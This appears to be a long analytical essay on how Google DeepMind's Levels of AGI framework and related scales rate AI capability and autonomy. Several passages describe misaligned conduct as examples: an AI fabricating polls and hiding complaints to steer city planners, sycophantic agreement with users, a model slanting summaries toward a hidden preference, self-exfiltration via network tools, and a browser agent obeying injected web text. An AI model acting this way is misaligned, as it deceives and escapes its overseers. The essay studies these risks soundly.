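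Legg's phrase, the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, is also an imperfect match for the Competent level. His standard is what ordinary people can do, while the table's standard is the median person who has the relevant skill. The two are nearly the same for reading a bus timetable but very different for reading X-rays, which most people can't do at all.

### Who counts as skilled

Percentiles pose a difficulty beyond the X-ray example. Every level above Emerging compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group changes with each task, and testers have to decide who is in it.

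Suppose that out of 1,000 adults, 200 know how to play chess and 20 of those belong to a club. Both the 200 players and the 20 club members are "skilled adults" in some sense. A program that beats all 180 casual players and five of the club members has beaten 92.5% of the players, which makes it an Expert, but only 25% of the club members, which isn't enough to make it even Competent.

Morris and colleagues' example suggests that they want the larger group, since they would compare a system's English writing with that of literate, fluent adults, not novelists. But they don't always follow this rule. They rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. Since most people can't draw, the right comparison was with people who can. DALL-E 2 may have done well against them too, but their reason doesn't show that.

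The changing comparison groups also make "Competent AGI" a more impressive achievement than its name suggests. Such a system would be about as good as a typical radiologist at reading X-rays, a typical tax lawyer at tax law and a typical translator at Finnish, and no human is all of these. It is still a reasonable target for judging whether AI could do the work of a whole economy.

Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in the comparison may use tools, and suggest that it depends on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a person driving a car that has modern safety features, since that is the realistic alternative. If this approach were applied widely, the performance required for each level would rise as AI improves. At the extreme, the top level would be nearly unreachable, because a person allowed to consult the system under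 test could copy its answers.

In a later DeepMind proposal, Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe, all authors of the original paper, would compare every system on every task with one representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a single standard, the well-educated adult. A fixed group makes scores on different tasks easier to compare and avoids having to decide who counts as a chess player. But it is a poor guide to specialized work such as reading X-rays, which most of the sample can't do.

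### Uneven profiles

Two systems at the same level can differ in ways that would matter to an employer. Under the majority rule, a system that scores 52 on eight of the ten tasks and 45 on the other two is a Competent AGI, and so is the invented system. But the first is mediocre at everything, while the invented system is a superb translator that hardly ever recognizes when it needs help.

Morris and colleagues saw this problem from the start. They recommended that each model's documentation list its mixture of levels, and they warned that the order in which a system acquires skills could affect safety. For example, a system that learned a lot of chemical engineering before it learned to reason about ethics might be dangerous. In *Levels of AGI*, her summary of the work, Morris (2024) wrote that uneven development was likely to be characteristic of AGI systems.

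In a later paper, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call the best AI models "jagged" because they match experts on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. They propose profiles and measures of jaggedness, which they suggest could change how people measure progress. This is a sensible way to handle unevenness, but it is also a concession that a single level gives very little information about a jagged system.

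Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the framework a valuable starting point but argue that its two columns for generality are not enough, because generality is a matter of degree. AlphaGo plays only Go, while its successor AlphaZero also plays chess and shogi, yet the table classifies both as "narrow".

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scale has six steps, from G.0 to G.5:

- G.0: no ability to perform a task in any domain
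- G.1: one specific task, such as a single game
- G.2: a set of closely related tasks, such as board games
- G.3: several domains that use different mental abilities
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: all of them

They put AlphaGo at G.1, and AlphaZero would presumably be at G.2. The scale distinguishes specialized systems better than two columns do. But it is less exact about performance, because most of its steps are described in terms of "mastery" or operating "successfully", with no percentiles. The invented system might be at G.4 if success means a median score and at G.3 if it means the 90th percentile.

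Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance. That range is a matter of degree, so testers could report how many tasks a system performs at or above each level, without deciding what "most" means. The invented system is Competent or better on eight tasks out of ten, Expert or better on four, and Exceptional on one.

### The missing test

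All of these ratings are estimates because no official test exists for assigning them. Morris and colleagues say that clear classification will require a standard benchmark, but they chose not to propose one because they thought the job was too complex for one paper and should involve people from many organizations and disciplines.

"Levels of AGI" describes a benchmark that would cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, learning and creativity. It would be a "living" benchmark, with a procedure for agreeing on new tasks, since no list can include everything an intelligent system might do. It would include psychologists' tests only after checks that they measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. The paper also tentatively favors testing dangerous abilities, such as deception, in a closed environment, because most of these abilities have good uses too.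 However, it raises the concern that a public test could help people who want to build harmful systems.

Marcus had already proposed something more concrete, a set of five tasks: cooking in a stranger's kitchen, understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues approve of attaching a test to a definition, but they doubt that passing these five would be enough. Their doubt is fair, though even a test with too few tasks can produce a result.

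Aguilera Briones examined whether several definitions of AGI could work as public standards, for example in a law or a contract. The Levels of AGI framework got the top mark for making generality an explicit requirement and for defining exactly what role autonomy plays. It got only a middle mark for being testable, for specifying which humans are used for comparison, and for keeping its rules stable over time. Aguilera Briones also notes that the choice of tests and the power to revise the levels remain linked to Google DeepMind, which builds the systems being rated, but adds that this doesn't show DeepMind has rated anything unfairly. Still, a government that wrote "Expert AGI" into a law would be relying on a company to define the term.

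The 2026 framework of Burnell and colleagues is DeepMind's main attempt to fill the gap. It doesn't need to define "most" because it treats a score below the median in any of its ten faculties as a significant weakness. The invented system would have such a weakness if either of its two low scores reflected a whole faculty. However, Burnell and colleagues don't say how their profiles translate into the old levels. A system above the median in all ten faculties sounds like a Competent AGI, but the median comes from a general sample rather than from skilled adults, so it would be easier to reach in specialized work.

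### Requiring metacognition while excluding processes

The framework's requirements include metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. This is surprising because metacognition seems to be a process, and the framework's first principle is to ignore processes.

"Levels of AGI" requires certain abilities, which can be judged by what a system does. For example, to find out whether a system knows when to ask for help, testers could give it 100 requests, 20 of which leave out something essential, such as the date of a flight. A system that asks a question in 18 of those 20 cases, and in only four of the other 80, has shown the ability, regardless of whether or how it reflected on what it didn't know.

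Burnell and colleagues hold the same view, and list abilities such as noticing one's own errors and judging how likely an answer is to be right. The second is easy to score, at least in principle. If a system assigns 80% confidence to each of 50 answers, about 40 should be correct.

This mostly removes the contradiction, though some difficulty remains with learning new skills. The chatbots of 2023 could learn a made-up word or a new card game during a conversation, but they generally couldn't remember it in the next one. Morris and colleagues still put them in the general column, so they presumably accepted learning that lasted only as long as a conversation, or set a very low standard for the Emerging level. Burnell and colleagues now say that truly robust and adaptive behavior requires a system to keep what it learns.

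More seriously, the paper doesn't settle how strict the requirement is. The third principle makes metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality, but when Morris and colleagues discuss testing, they leave open whether there are any tasks, such as metacognitive ones, that a system must always pass. If there are none, the invented system is a Competent AGI under the majority rule, even though its two lowest scores are for learning an unfamiliar game and knowing when to ask for help. If a system must reach the median on both of those tasks, the invented system is only an Emerging AGI, and would remain one even if it scored 99 on the other eight.

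## Levels of AGI: the autonomy scale

Morris and colleagues divide autonomy into six levels. Each level describes how a person and an AI system share a job, and is named after the role the AI plays.

| Level and role | Who does what | Examples | Capability said to unlock it | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil, typing in a text editor | None | Only the existing ones |
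| 1: Tool | The human fully controls the task and automates dull parts of it | Search engine, grammar checker, app that translates a sign | Possible: Emerging Narrow AI. Likely: Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a human calls on it | Summarizing documents, generating code, choosing most of a person's entertainment | Possible: Competent Narrow AI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
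| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI are equals who coordinate goals and tasks | Training with a chess program, socializing with AI characters | Possible: Emerging AGI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating the AI as a person, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the human gives guidance and feedback or does subtasks | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Possible: Exceptional Narrow AI. Likely: Expert AGI | Widespread ennui, mass job losses, people feeling less exceptional |
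| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that works by itself | Likely: Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Two of the names on the autonomy scale are confusing. "Expert" is Level 4 for autonomy but Level 3 for performance. "Agent" means only a fully autonomous system on this scale, although a collaborator that pursues a shared goal also has agency in the broader sense.

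Some of the examples don't fit their descriptions well either. A biologist who gives AlphaFold an amino acid sequence and gets back a structure is still in charge of her research, so AlphaFold seems to belong at the consultant level. But Morris and colleagues put protein folding at Level 4, where the AI leads.

### What unlocking means

The central claim is that greater capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". A more capable system makes more roles feasible, and people choose among them. Their choice may vary with the circumstances. For example, an AGI that people use only to correct spelling is still an AGI, but its autonomy level is 1.

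Morris and colleagues give four kinds of reasons for choosing less autonomy than a system could handle. For example, even if a car could drive itself anywhere, learners would need to practice (education), some people would drive for fun (enjoyment), examiners would need to watch candidates drive (assessment), and a person might need to take over if bad weather made the sensors fail (safety).

A company can give a poor model a credit card and leave it unsupervised, even though the word "unlock" suggests that a role is unavailable until a system is capable enough. The unlocking column contains predictions about when people could *successfully* deploy and adopt a role. "Possible" and "likely" are estimates, with no probabilities or test behind them. The particular pairings in the table could therefore turn out to be wrong, but the claim that capability doesn't determine autonomy is close to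 a plain fact about how people use tools.

The table lists only general systems as unlocking Level 5, full autonomy, which looks doubtful even without new evidence. Morris and colleagues say that a car able to drive itself anywhere would probably be an Exceptional or Superhuman *Narrow* AI, yet if its passengers can sleep all the way, it seems to be fully autonomous. The passenger's choice of destination doesn't seem to rule out Level 5, since the owner of a personal assistant also chooses what it should do.

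### Why narrow systems need higher ratings

A narrow system generally needs a higher performance rating than a general one to fill the same role. For example, an AI consultant is likely to succeed if it is either an Expert Narrow AI or an Emerging AGI, which is rated two levels lower.

General systems are better at some tasks than others, so an Emerging AGI may be Competent or even Expert at some of them. Suppose a program that only summarizes reports and a general model both summarize at the 92nd percentile, but the general model is poor at most other things. The program is an Expert Narrow AI and the model is an Emerging AGI, yet either would serve a manager who wants a summary equally well.

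The difference is therefore mostly in the labels. It also suggests that performance on the task at hand unlocks a role, and that the overall level is only a rough guide to that performance. For example, an Emerging AGI that is excellent at summarizing reports but terrible at bookkeeping has unlocked the consultant role only for the first task.

Generality itself can still help. Morris and colleagues think the top three roles may work well only if a system has certain metacognitive and social abilities, such as learning when to ask for help and modeling what other people know. A chess program, which has none of these abilities, can show a student the best move but can't tell that she has misunderstood the position, and this limits it as a collaborator.

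### One model in four roles

Suppose a museum is sending an exhibition to four cities, and its curator has access to a model that testers have rated a Competent AGI. She first uses it to fix spelling mistakes in the wall labels. Then she has it summarize each of 60 loan agreements. Next, she and the model plan the tour together over several days, making about 40 decisions. For example, the model identifies that one city's gallery is too humid for the drawings, and she moves that stop to the winter. Finally, she gives the model an email account and a budget, tells it to run the tour, and goes away for six weeks.

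| Use | The curator's part | Capability rating | Autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting labels | Writes the labels and accepts or rejects changes | Competent AGI | 1, tool |
| Summarizing agreements | Asks for summaries and reads them | Competent AGI | 2, consultant |
| Planning the tour | Shares the decisions | Competent AGI | 3, collaborator |
| Running the tour | None for six weeks | Competent AGI | 5, agent, if it qualifies |

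The model is the same throughout, so its rating doesn't change, assuming the testers also let it use email and spend money. The differences are in who starts the work, who makes the decisions, and whether anyone can catch a mistake before it has consequences.

Risk also changes with the level of autonomy. Suppose the model gets one in every 200 summaries, decisions or actions wrong. On average, the 60 summaries contain 0.3 mistakes and the 40 joint decisions contain 0.2, and the curator has a chance to notice each one. If running the tour takes 800 actions, about four will be wrong, and nobody will notice them until they have consequences, such as a crate of drawings arriving in the wrong city. This is a good argument for recording autonomy separately, because the capability rating alone would indicate the same risk for all four uses.

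By the table's predictions, the curator in the last use has also given the model too much autonomy for its level. A Competent AGI is likely to succeed as a collaborator, but full autonomy is supposed to require an Exceptional AGI.

### Ten ways to share a decision

Engineers were making scales like this long before anyone wrote about AGI. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how operators remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the depths at which they could no longer work safely, and no robot could do the work alone, so engineers had to decide how to divide it between a person and a computer.

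Their list of ten levels became a standard reference. Applied to the museum's choice of a shipping company, it looks like this:

1. The curator chooses without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It books that company if she approves.
6. It books the company unless she objects within a set time.
7. It books the company and then has to tell her.
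8. It tells her only if she asks.
9. It tells her only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores her.

Morris and colleagues describe these older scales as computer-centered because the scales rate how much control the designer hands over to the computer. They describe their own scale as concerned with the style of interaction. The contrast seems overstated, since nearly every step on the 1978 list includes something the human does or finds out.

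The 1978 list is more exact about approval and reporting. It matters a great deal to the curator whether a model must wait for approval, allow an hour for objections, or only send a note afterward, but none of the six roles specifies which. The 1978 list has no place, though, for the joint planning in which she and the model change each other's minds. The list also shows that full autonomy in Morris and colleagues' sense isn't the most extreme kind. Their Level 5 agent knows when to consult people, so it would never be at the list's tenth step, where the computer ignores them.

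A single autonomy level can also hide how a person and a model divide the parts of a job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four stages that can each be automated to a different degree: getting information, analyzing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The museum's model might collect and compare quotes by itself, leave the choice to the curator, and then make the booking by itself, which is high automation at three stages and low at one. On the six-role scale, the model could count as a consultant because the curator decides, or as an expert because the model does nearly everything else.

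Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to consider how automation affects the people who remain involved, including whether they become complacent or lose their skills. Morris and colleagues list much the same dangers, which they call "over-trust" and "de-skilling", at their two lowest levels of AI use.

### What the driving levels include

The self-driving levels on which Morris and colleagues modeled their framework come from SAE, an engineering standards body. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six of them:

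- Level 0: no driving automation.
- Level 1: the car assists with either steering or speed.
- Level 2: the car handles both, but the driver watches the road and supervises.
- Level 3: the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the user must be ready to take over when it asks.
- Level 4: the car does all the driving in certain conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop without anyone's help.
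- Level 5: the car can drive itself wherever and whenever a typical human driver could.

The conditions a system works in are as important as its level. Driverless airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades because they run on closed routes where hardly anything unexpected happens. They are highly autonomous but have very little capability. The driving standard therefore requires stating both a system's level and the conditions in which it is meant to work.

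The AGI framework has no equivalent of the second fact. Morris and colleagues say that the task, the interface and the situation affect risk, but their scale specifies only the AI's role. This matters for unlocking, because an engineer can make full autonomy feasible by simplifying the surroundings instead of improving the system. The museum might safely let a mediocre model run a tour by itself if all four stops were in the museum's own buildings and the model could choose only from a fixed list of dates.

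The driving standard is also useful because manufacturers assign the level according to what they designed the car to do. A Level 3 car is still Level 3 if its user is asleep when it signals him to take over. Morris and colleagues don't say whether their levels describe the intended role or the actual one. If the curator is supposed to approve every booking but clicks "yes" without reading, the model is unsupervised in practice, even though she is leading on paper. What she actually does matters more for assessing risk than her intended role.

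### High automation with high control

All of these scales run along one line, from the human in charge to the machine in charge. Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to this in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks the 1978 list led designers to assume that more automation must mean less human control, and that SAE made the same mistake. He notes that Sheridan himself was surprised by how seriously people took the ten levels.

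Shneiderman puts automation on one axis and human control on another, which gives four combinations:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Elevators, cameras |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers |

Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high automation with high human control in most complicated tasks. A good digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer decides what to photograph and when. An airbag is different because it has to act before anyone could approve it. Shneiderman also warns against too much automation or too much human control. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system could push the nose down. Its designers were so confident in it that the manual didn't mention it, and pilots weren't trained to override it. Too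 much human control is also dangerous, which is why some trains prevent their drivers from taking a curve too fast. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a review of the field, still uses his framework and treats over-automation and over-control as separate kinds of failure.

Morris and colleagues call Shneiderman's view compatible with theirs. The two may be compatible in spirit, but their scale runs from a human who does everything to a fully autonomous AI, which is the kind of scale he criticized. He also denies that computers are teammates or collaborators, and their Level 3 is called "collaborator". He thinks that designers will make better use of computers' abilities if they stop thinking of computers as partners, and that good design includes clear human responsibility. When a human and an AI have equal roles, it is harder to say who is responsible.

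Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold the opposite view to Shneiderman, that a system can become more autonomous only if people direct or oversee it less often and less strongly. Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as control. A passenger in a self-driving taxi rarely intervenes, so she has little control if control is measured by interventions, but a lot if it means being able to set the destination and stop the car whenever she wants.

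But the ability to stop a system is of little use to someone who doesn't know what it is doing. The taxi passenger can see what the car is doing by looking out of the window. The curator could cancel the tour with one email, but she won't think to if she doesn't hear about the missing crate. To have high control during those six weeks, she would need prompt reports, time to read them, and an easy way to undo bookings. Those changes would probably move her model down Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale, even if it still did all the work.

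### A level for each use

The scale describes how people use a system, so a model has no single level of autonomy. The museum's model is at four levels in one tour. A buyer could reasonably ask about the highest level the model can handle, which is a question about its capability.

*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) uses the Levels of AGI framework to sort agents into five classes, including a "Collaborator-level Agent". This treats a role that a person gives a system as a type of system. The classification may be convenient for products with only one use, but the same software would change class whenever its owner turned approvals on or off.

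The six roles also combine several questions that can have different answers. A consultant is defined partly by who starts the work, since it acts only when called on. A collaborator is defined by who sets the goals, and an expert by who leads. A bank's fraud detector, for example, might watch every payment without being asked and alert a clerk, who decides what to do. It starts the work, so it isn't a consultant. It doesn't lead or share decisions, so it isn't an expert or a collaborator. "Tool" is perhaps the closest role, although the clerk doesn't fully control the task if she sees only the payments the detector picks out.

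### The unsupervised agent that shouldn't be

The hardest case for the scale is the one the museum has created, a system that works alone but isn't good enough to do so. Morris and colleagues say their definition of Level 5 also implicitly assumes that the AI can act in an aligned way, roughly as people intend, without constant oversight, and that it knows when to consult them.

If so, the museum's model isn't at Level 5, since it sends drawings to the wrong city without asking anyone. It isn't at Level 4 either, because nobody is giving it guidance or feedback, and the lower levels fit even worse. So the scale has no clear place for an unsupervised but unreliable agent, which is probably the kind that safety inspectors most need to classify.

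The assumption that a Level 5 agent is aligned also seems to conflict with the table, which lists misalignment as one of the main risks at Level 5. An agent that is aligned by definition can't be misaligned. But Morris and colleagues write only that such an AI *can* act in an aligned fashion, which leaves open that it sometimes won't. Or they may mean that misalignment is the danger of trying to reach Level 5 and failing. The survey of security risks goes further and calls its highest class "Value-Aligned Agent", which leaves no class for a fully autonomous agent with bad values.

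The driving standard solves this simply by basing the level on how the work is meant to be divided between driver and car, and recording failures separately. A car designed to drive itself anywhere keeps its level even if it gets stuck on a particular road. On this approach, the museum's model would be at Level 5 because the museum left it alone, and its fitness for that role would be judged separately. Describing the model as "Level 5 and unfit" is more useful than giving it no level.

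### A scale without volition

None of the six levels requires a system to form or endorse its own goals. The example at Level 5 is a personal assistant, which presumably serves the goals of the person it assists. Level 3 comes closest, because human and AI coordinate their "goals & tasks". But when the museum's model suggests a winter date, it is proposing an intermediate goal that serves a tour the museum came up with.

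An earlier scale, in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), has four levels of autonomy. The lowest is for simple controllers and if-statements, and the next is for limited, well-understood systems such as image classifiers and GPT-2, an early language model. The third is for agents with goals that interact repeatedly with an environment. The highest is for agents that can act independently on "intrinsic motivation", such as humans and AGI. According to the paper, an AI at this level can be considered an AGI, because so much autonomy requires high intelligence.

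That inference seems wrong. A cat acts on its own motives and has no general intelligence by human standards, and the museum's model may be very intelligent and still get its goals from a curator. On the 2021 scale, the model would stay at the third level throughout the tour, because leaving it alone for six weeks doesn't give it motives. On Morris and colleagues' scale, it moves from tool to agent. The 2021 scale uses "autonomy" to mean having motives, while Morris and colleagues use it to mean the absence of supervision.

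SAE avoids the word "autonomy", partly because in law it means self-government, and even the most advanced self-driving car obeys its user's commands.

Leaving volition out is consistent with defining AGI by capability, but it leaves a gap in the assessment of risk. Suppose the model had acquired a preference of its own for one of the four cities. While summarizing loan agreements, it could make that city's terms sound better. The scale would rate it as a consultant and list too much trust as a risk, but the rating would not show that the model had an aim to hide.

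### Autonomy in DeepMind's safety plan

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, which covers Exceptional AGI, Shah and colleagues treat autonomy as one of the things designers decide, and they don't divide the risks by autonomy level. Legg and Dafoe, who worked on the original framework, are among the plan's coauthors.

They agree that giving a system more ways to act creates new risks. A misaligned system could more easily copy itself out of the company if it had tools for scanning networks. Strict control over tools therefore matters much more for agents than for systems that only converse.

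But Shah and colleagues also apply the term "misalignment" to AI systems that aren't autonomous agents. They define it as an AI system knowingly causing harm that its developer didn't intend, with a broad sense of "knowingly" that covers biases learned in training. One of their examples is an assistant that comments on arguments. In an experiment they cite, its verdict agreed with the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. In a hypothetical example, an AI helps to plan a city and becomes set on giving every neighborhood the same layout. It persuades the planners, invents polls that show public support, and hides complaints.

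The planners in this story make the final decision, so the AI is at most their collaborator, but they still lose control of the result. Human approval offers little protection if it is based on information the system supplies. Morris and colleagues don't claim that their table lists every risk at each level, and this story is evidence against reading it that way. Someone who did would look for misalignment only in the role where no person is present, and miss it in the others.

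Shah and colleagues suggest several ways to design systems with less autonomy. An agent can ask what the user wants before it starts, explain its plan, and get approval before any important step, such as an expensive purchase. Under what they call "bounded autonomy", a system does only well-defined tasks with a fixed set of resources, more like a service than an independent worker. Following Drexler, they argue that this loses little, because tasks such as finding cures for diseases need deep expertise but rarely full autonomy.

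They acknowledge that these designs require effort from users, who may resent getting too many requests for approval. In 2025, they thought agents were unreliable enough that people had to check the work anyway. As agents improve, people will have less need to check, and may prefer not to be interrupted. Developers would then have to ask for supervision purely for safety. So the improvement that unlocks a higher level of autonomy also removes the everyday reason for staying at a lower one.

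Shah and colleagues also want systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that they cooperate when people try to correct them and help keep people informed and in control. Corrigibility is a propensity, so neither scale measures it. A highly capable system could be corrigible or not at any level of autonomy, and the difference would matter most when someone tried to reduce its autonomy.

Owners can also limit what a system can affect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as properties that developers can restrict separately in systems with safety-critical functions. One of its methods for limiting autonomy is sandboxing, which restricts the ways an agent can directly influence the world. The museum could let its model spend six weeks running a simulated tour, with invented galleries and a pretend budget. The model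 would work unsupervised, so its role would be as autonomous as before, but the real drawings would not leave the museum.

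## Other scales and measured autonomy: can capability and autonomy be rated apart?

Morris and colleagues defended separating capability from autonomy with examples of how people might use a system. Researchers have since proposed other scales that divide the two differently, and have begun to measure what agents and their users actually do.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is the person or AI agent that makes the original request. The paper names each level after the user's role, whereas Morris and colleagues name theirs after the AI's role, so the two scales are easy to confuse. For example, a "consultant" is an AI that waits for requests on Morris and colleagues' scale, but a human who gives advice on Feng,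 McDonald and Zhang's.

To show that autonomy is a design decision, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent at all five levels. At each level, the agent has the same model, tools and computer, and the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarizes reports on demand | Plans and controls everything |
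| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work | Edits the plan, takes over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice and preferences | Comments, pauses the work, requests changes |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Approves or rejects |
| L5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report | Reads the activity log, or switches the agent off |

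Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

Unlike Morris and colleagues, they think powerful models make agents more effective at every level, not just the higher ones. For example, an L3 agent has the difficult task of working out what its user knows and when to ask. Conversely, a fairly weak agent can work alone if the job is simple and well defined.

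The proposed test for autonomy combines the help an agent needs with the help its design calls for, which the framework was meant to keep apart. In an "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores below a chosen threshold, the testers repeat the tasks with increasing help from a user, and the agent's level depends on how much help it needed. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and an agent scores 60% alone, 75% with approvals and 85% with advice, which makes it an L3 agent. If its developer installs a better model that scores 82% alone, it becomes an L5 agent, even though nobody has changed how it is supposed to treat its user. A highly capable agent that waits for permission before every step would also fail the first round, but because of its design rather than a lack of ability.

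The design matters more for another proposal by Feng and colleagues, "autonomy certificates". An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, tools and surroundings, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. Feng and colleagues warn against relying too much on the level. An agent that can earn money on its own once its user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that doesn't need the click.

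### Four scores for each agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5. Their autonomy scale adapts the one for self-driving cars. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters. An agent that can only observe gets 0. Any other agent in effect gets 1 to 3 points for how much it can change its environment, plus 0 if it acts in a simulation, 1 if it acts through people, or 2 if it acts directly on the physical world.

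They apply the scales to four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 for autonomy because it composes answers by itself but needs a person to start the conversation and check the results. It scores 2 for efficacy because it can affect the world only through its readers. Its goal complexity is 3 because it handles complicated requests but can't break the hardest ones into parts to reason through them. Its generality is also 3 because it can translate, give advice and look things up.

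The Waymo car gets 4 for autonomy because it drives itself but may ask remote staff for help in unusual situations. Its efficacy is 4 because it moves a heavy object through real traffic and its actions are hard to undo. It gets 4 for goal complexity because it must plan a route and balance safety, speed and comfort. It gets only 2 for generality because all it does is drive.

The car is two levels above the chatbot in autonomy and one level below it in generality. Like the driverless airport shuttles, it is highly autonomous but not general. However, four hand-picked systems aren't enough to establish a trend.

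The profiles are less useful for separating autonomy from performance, because none of the four scores measures how well a system does its job. A merely competent Go program could have much the same profile as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players. The scales also describe what a system "can" do without oversight, so a high autonomy score is partly a judgment about ability. Goal complexity is even closer to capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating it from how long the same tasks take people, as one of the best-known capability tests does.

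The top level of goal complexity is for agents that can also generate their own goals "in an unbounded way". This ability is close to volition and seems out of place on a scale of difficulty, because even the hardest goal can be assigned.

### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues grade agents by how much control passes from the person to the system. They argue that nobody should build agents of the highest grade, because the risks to people grow as users give up control.

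For a single job, this is usually right, as with the museum tour that nobody was checking. But Feng and colleagues describe two possible exceptions: an agent working in a closed simulation, and an agent handling material so complicated that a user's corrections would make the result worse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are aligned and significantly limited.

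The argument is harder to apply when comparing different jobs. An agent that sorts holiday photos on its own is more autonomous than one that suggests drug doses to a doctor, but much less dangerous. Feng and colleagues also note that Mitchell and colleagues use "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably, which makes it harder to tell whether a risk comes from giving an agent more tools or from watching it less closely.

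### Thirty products

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues used the five user roles to rate 30 prominent products as of the end of 2025. They relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the products behaved.

| Kind of product | Number | Usual autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | L1 to L3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 |
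| Business platforms, while a customer sets up an agent | 13 | L1 to L2 |
| The same platforms, once the agent is running | 13 | L3 to L5 |

Nearly all of these products use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so differences between models are unlikely to explain most of the spread in autonomy levels. The search company Perplexity offers ordinary search at L2 and a "deep research" mode at L5. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, at L2 to L4, asks for approval before it pays for anything, while Perplexity's browser agent Comet, at L4 to L5, carries on without asking. HubSpot's business agents require approval by default, but a customer can set one to start whenever a record changes and to act without approval, which makes it L5.

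The index can't show whether more capable systems tend to be more autonomous, because it left out agents that couldn't pursue fairly complex goals and products that didn't reach L2 in any mode of use.

Some of the highest ratings depend on how Feng and colleagues define the levels. Comet ranks so high partly because its users can't easily step in once they have sent a request. By this standard, a developer can make a product more autonomous by removing the pause button, which reduces users' control but doesn't make the product any better at working alone. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet could treat malicious text on a web page as a command, a mistake that a competent human assistant would be expected to avoid.

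### How long Claude works between stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at usage instead of design. Its most detailed data come from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The study measured "turns". A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then declined somewhat.

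This rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic argues that capability alone therefore can't explain it, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercise, which it calls a "deployment overhang". But better models could still be the main cause of a gradual rise if users take weeks to discover what a new model can do.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used Claude Code around ten times. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

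That explanation is plausible, though not the only one. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some new users may not have changed the settings yet.

The clearest sign that capability and autonomy rise together comes from the use of Claude Code by the company's own staff. From August to December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

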